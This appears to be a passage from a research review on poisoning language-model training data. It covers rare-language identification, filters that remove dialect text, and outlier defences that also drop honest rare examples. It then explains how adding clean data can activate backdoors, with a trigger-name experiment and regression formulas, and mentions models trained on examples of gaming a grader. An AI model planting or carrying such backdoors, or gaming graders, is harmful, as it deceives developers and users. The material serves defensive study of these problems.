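Graf and colleagues suggest that attackers may find it easier to saturate the web in a low-resource language. They did not test this, and could not have, because their pipeline keeps only English pages. The experiment also included no obscure subjects, so it does not show whether tuning removes false claims about them as effectively as it does for the subjects tested.

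The number of pages in a language also limits poisoning through comments. Suppose the English survival rates held in every language, and an attacker commented on every page they could in a crawl of two billion pages. About 1,300 poisoned pages would survive in Tamil, 80 in Kinyarwanda and three in Dzongkha. The attacker would need far fewer comments to cover Kinyarwanda than English, but could not get 250 poisoned pages in Kinyarwanda from one crawl. The maximum share of poisoned pages would be the same in every language.

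### Identifying rare languages

A multilingual pipeline has to sort pages by language before it can filter them, and small error rates matter much more for rare languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes how its developers built a multilingual web dataset, explains the problem in terms of precision, the share of pages labelled as a language that are really in it:

precision = r·x / (r·x + f·(1 − x))

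Here *x* is the language's true share of the web, *r* is the share of pages in the language that the detector recognizes, and *f* is the share of other pages that it wrongly assigns to the language.

Kinyarwanda has about 60,000 pages in a crawl of two billion. If a language detector recognizes 90% of them, it finds 54,000. If it mislabels one in 10,000 of the other pages as Kinyarwanda, it adds about 200,000 wrong ones, so only 21% of the pages it labels Kinyarwanda are correct. With the same error rates, more than 99.9% of the pages it labels English would be correct.

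Developers can remove many pages in the wrong language by keeping only those that contain words typical of the right one. *FineWeb2* ran a check of this kind on 1,900 languages, and the results indicated that most had data in the right language. The risk of including wrong-language pages is greatest when a rare language closely resembles a common one.

Language detectors are also less accurate on web text than older tests suggest. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 language varieties, labelled mostly by native speakers. Most detectors had average F1 scores between 57% and 73%, counting only languages they were designed to recognize. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, scored 69%, compared with 97% on clean translated sentences and 93% on Bible text. The Bible makes up most of GlotLID's training data for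 many rare languages.

Even these scores may be too high for the rarest languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing detectors to find text for the native speakers to label, so the test leaves out text that those detectors never recognize.

When language identification is poor, a developer who counts pages by their language label may greatly overestimate how many clean pages it has in a rare language. Mislabelled text can also carry poison into a rare region, as it did in the attack on Malay-to-Javanese translation.

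There is little evidence on quality filters outside English. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models learned more from repeated passes over a small, strictly filtered dataset than from one pass over a larger, less filtered one. German has plenty of text to discard, and the study left other kinds of language to future work. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes artificial training text for Indian languages, reported that English names distorted a filter that scores how predictable a text is. Neither study tested whether the filters catch poison.

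### Honest text that filters remove

The best-measured loss of honest text to filtering concerns dialects of English. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, an early cleaned version of Common Crawl whose developers had removed every page containing a word from a list of offensive terms. This filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Many removed pages were harmless. Only 31% of a sample belonged to groups of largely sexual documents, while others concerned medicine, science or law.

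Newer filters use trained models instead of word lists, but most still favour standard English. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web documents in African American and mainstream White English. Thirteen gave the African American English documents lower average scores, making them more likely to be removed. The study doesn't give removal rates comparable to those for C4. Such rates would depend on the cut-off each developer sets.

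Deas and colleagues also measured how much African American English remained in 12 training datasets. The share was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. The datasets draw on different sources, so filtering doesn't explain the whole difference.

Even these small shares overstate the amount of genuine dialect text. Human annotators found features of African American English in fewer than half of the documents that a classifier had picked out from C4. They thought about half of the documents with these features were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect.

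*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says that current pipelines in effect filter out minority dialects and low-resource languages, partly because language identification is unreliable. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) makes a similar point about dialects, citing a 2022 study. Both papers rely on earlier measurements, so they are weak evidence about leading developers' private pipelines.

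Removing honest dialect text could help an attacker. Suppose 1,000 honest documents about a local subject are in African American English and ten poisoned ones are in standard English. At the removal rates measured for C4, about 580 honest documents and nine poisoned ones would remain. The ratio of poison to honest text would rise from 1% to 1.6%. No study has measured this effect directly.

Filtering less would keep more rare text, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that it can also produce better models. The researchers compared a sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions. An English filter kept 28.2% of the text, and a full modern pipeline kept 2.1%. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted English text best when they learned from the unfiltered sample. The researchers estimate that reaching this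 point with all of Common Crawl might take about 10^30 arithmetic operations.

Large models in these experiments also tolerated random strings and documents with shuffled words. That does not show they would resist poison, which pushes a model towards a particular answer. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false text resembling high-quality writing could still do harm.

### Removing outliers

Other defences try to remove poison during training by dropping examples that are unlike the rest. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduced one for image classifiers, called EPIC. It compares the examples' gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's parameters. Within each category, EPIC chooses a set of representative images and assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then drops any representative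 with no other images assigned to it, and repeats the process as training continues.

EPIC is based on the reasoning that an effective poisoned image must have a gradient similar to that of an image from another category. During training, the gradients of poisoned images move away from those of their own category along different paths, so most end up isolated in low-density regions. With 1% of the training images poisoned, EPIC reduced one attack's success rate from 45% to 1%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.95% to 90.26%.

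An honest example can also be isolated if the training data contain few others like it. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Like Oil and Water* on two image datasets with rare groups. One task was to tell water birds from land birds, with few pictures of water birds on land. The other was to recognize blond hair, with few pictures of blond men. EPIC removed images from these rare groups at about the same rate as poisoned images, and at a much higher rate than common ones.

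To measure the harm, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared ordinary EPIC with a version that could not remove honest images of rare groups. Ordinary EPIC's accuracy on the worst-performing group was 3.2 to 14.3 points lower. Overall accuracy differed by at most 1.2 points, so a developer who checked only the average could easily miss the damage.

The protected version stopped the attacks about as well as ordinary EPIC, so removing the honest rare images had added almost no security. But the researchers could protect those images only because they already knew which ones were honest.

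Methods designed to help rare groups also amplified poison. One method trains a model, then upsamples the examples it got wrong when training a second model. In the blond-hair task, it selected 97% of the images of blond men but also 99.9% of the poisoned images. A backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison out of the upsampled set. Combining this kind of method with EPIC did not solve the problem, because settings strict enough to stop the attack removed too many rare images, and looser settings left poison in the data to be upsampled.

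Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, mislabelled poison is usually harder to learn than honest rare examples. A method that upsamples the hardest examples to learn will then select the poison first. They suggest comparing training data with a small trusted set that represents every group, but such a set is difficult to collect. These experiments used images, so the size of the effect in text is unknown, but a document in Dzongkha would probably look unusual in a mostly English dataset whether or not it was poisoned.

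### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to a poisoned dataset can create a backdoor that the poison alone would not have produced. A developer who can't find the poison therefore can't assume that diluting it is safe.

Their main experiment used *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output shows no sign of it. They told Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The 5,000 examples contained numbers but no German words. They then fine-tuned the original model on these examples and asked it ordinary questions.

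The fine-tuned model never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 number sequences that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned examples produced at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were.

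The pattern also appeared without subliminal learning. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on 600 examples of outdated bird names, again with "Michael" as the trigger. This made it write like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users raised the rate to 71.9%. In a small image classifier, adding clean images raised a backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on digits that the researchers had not poisoned.

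### Why contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression, a statistical model that penalizes large coefficients. One feature represents the task (continuing number sequences) and another represents the trigger (the name Michael). The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so either could explain the trait. The task is a much stronger signal than a single name, so the regression can fit the data with a smaller coefficient on the task. It therefore links the trait mostly to the task. Ordinary questions contain no number sequences, so the trait does not appear.

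Clean number sequences contain the task without the trait. They rule out the task as an explanation, which leaves the name. The model predicts that a question containing the trigger will produce a fraction *L* of the original trait:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants *a* and *c* represent the penalties on the task and the trigger, and *a* is much smaller than *c*. The table uses the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500.

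| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match (*q*) | Predicted *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.25 |

The experiments broadly agree with these predictions. The German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number sequences with general instructions, and also when they removed the names from every example. With 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor.

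Adding clean data sometimes raised the rate of misaligned answers even when the data were not closely matched. In a test with examples of gaming a grading system, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time after training on poison alone, 15.7% with closely matched clean data added, and 9.7% with general instructions added. Adding mathematics problems did not raise the rate.

The regression only partly explains the results. It does not account for a Gemma model that learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data. Nor does it explain why adding clean data weakened the effect again once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only small language models and did not test pretraining.

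### Adding majority data or honest rare data

All the clean data that strengthened a backdoor lacked the trigger. Honest examples that contain it should work against the backdoor, because they show the trigger without the trait. Clarke and colleagues did not vary the number of such examples, but their regression can be extended to include them. If nₕ honest examples contain both the task and the trigger, solving it again gives

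L = nₚ/(nₚ + nₕ) × 1 / (1 + c/(nₚ + nₕ) + c/(a + q·n_c))

With 5,000 poisoned examples and 100,000 closely matched clean ones, adding 5,000 honest examples that contain the trigger lowers the predicted *L* from 0.76 to 0.43, and adding 20,000 lowers it to 0.19. As all the counts grow, the second factor approaches 1 and *L* approaches nₚ/(nₚ + nₕ), the poisoned share of the examples that contain the trigger.

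If a rare language can act as a trigger, English examples of the same task would provide contrast and could link the planted behaviour more firmly to that language. Honest examples in the rare language would weaken that link. But if the trigger is one unusual word in that language, honest text without the word would also provide contrast. A developer would need honest examples containing the word, which are hard to find without knowing what it is. If the word is invented, there may be no such examples.

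GPT-4o's backdoors spread widely after fine-tuning with no clean examples in other languages, which weakly suggests that languages can work this way.

If they can, a developer could fine-tune a test model on a Kinyarwanda dataset alone to check it, find nothing wrong, and then unknowingly create the backdoor by mixing the same dataset with clean English examples.
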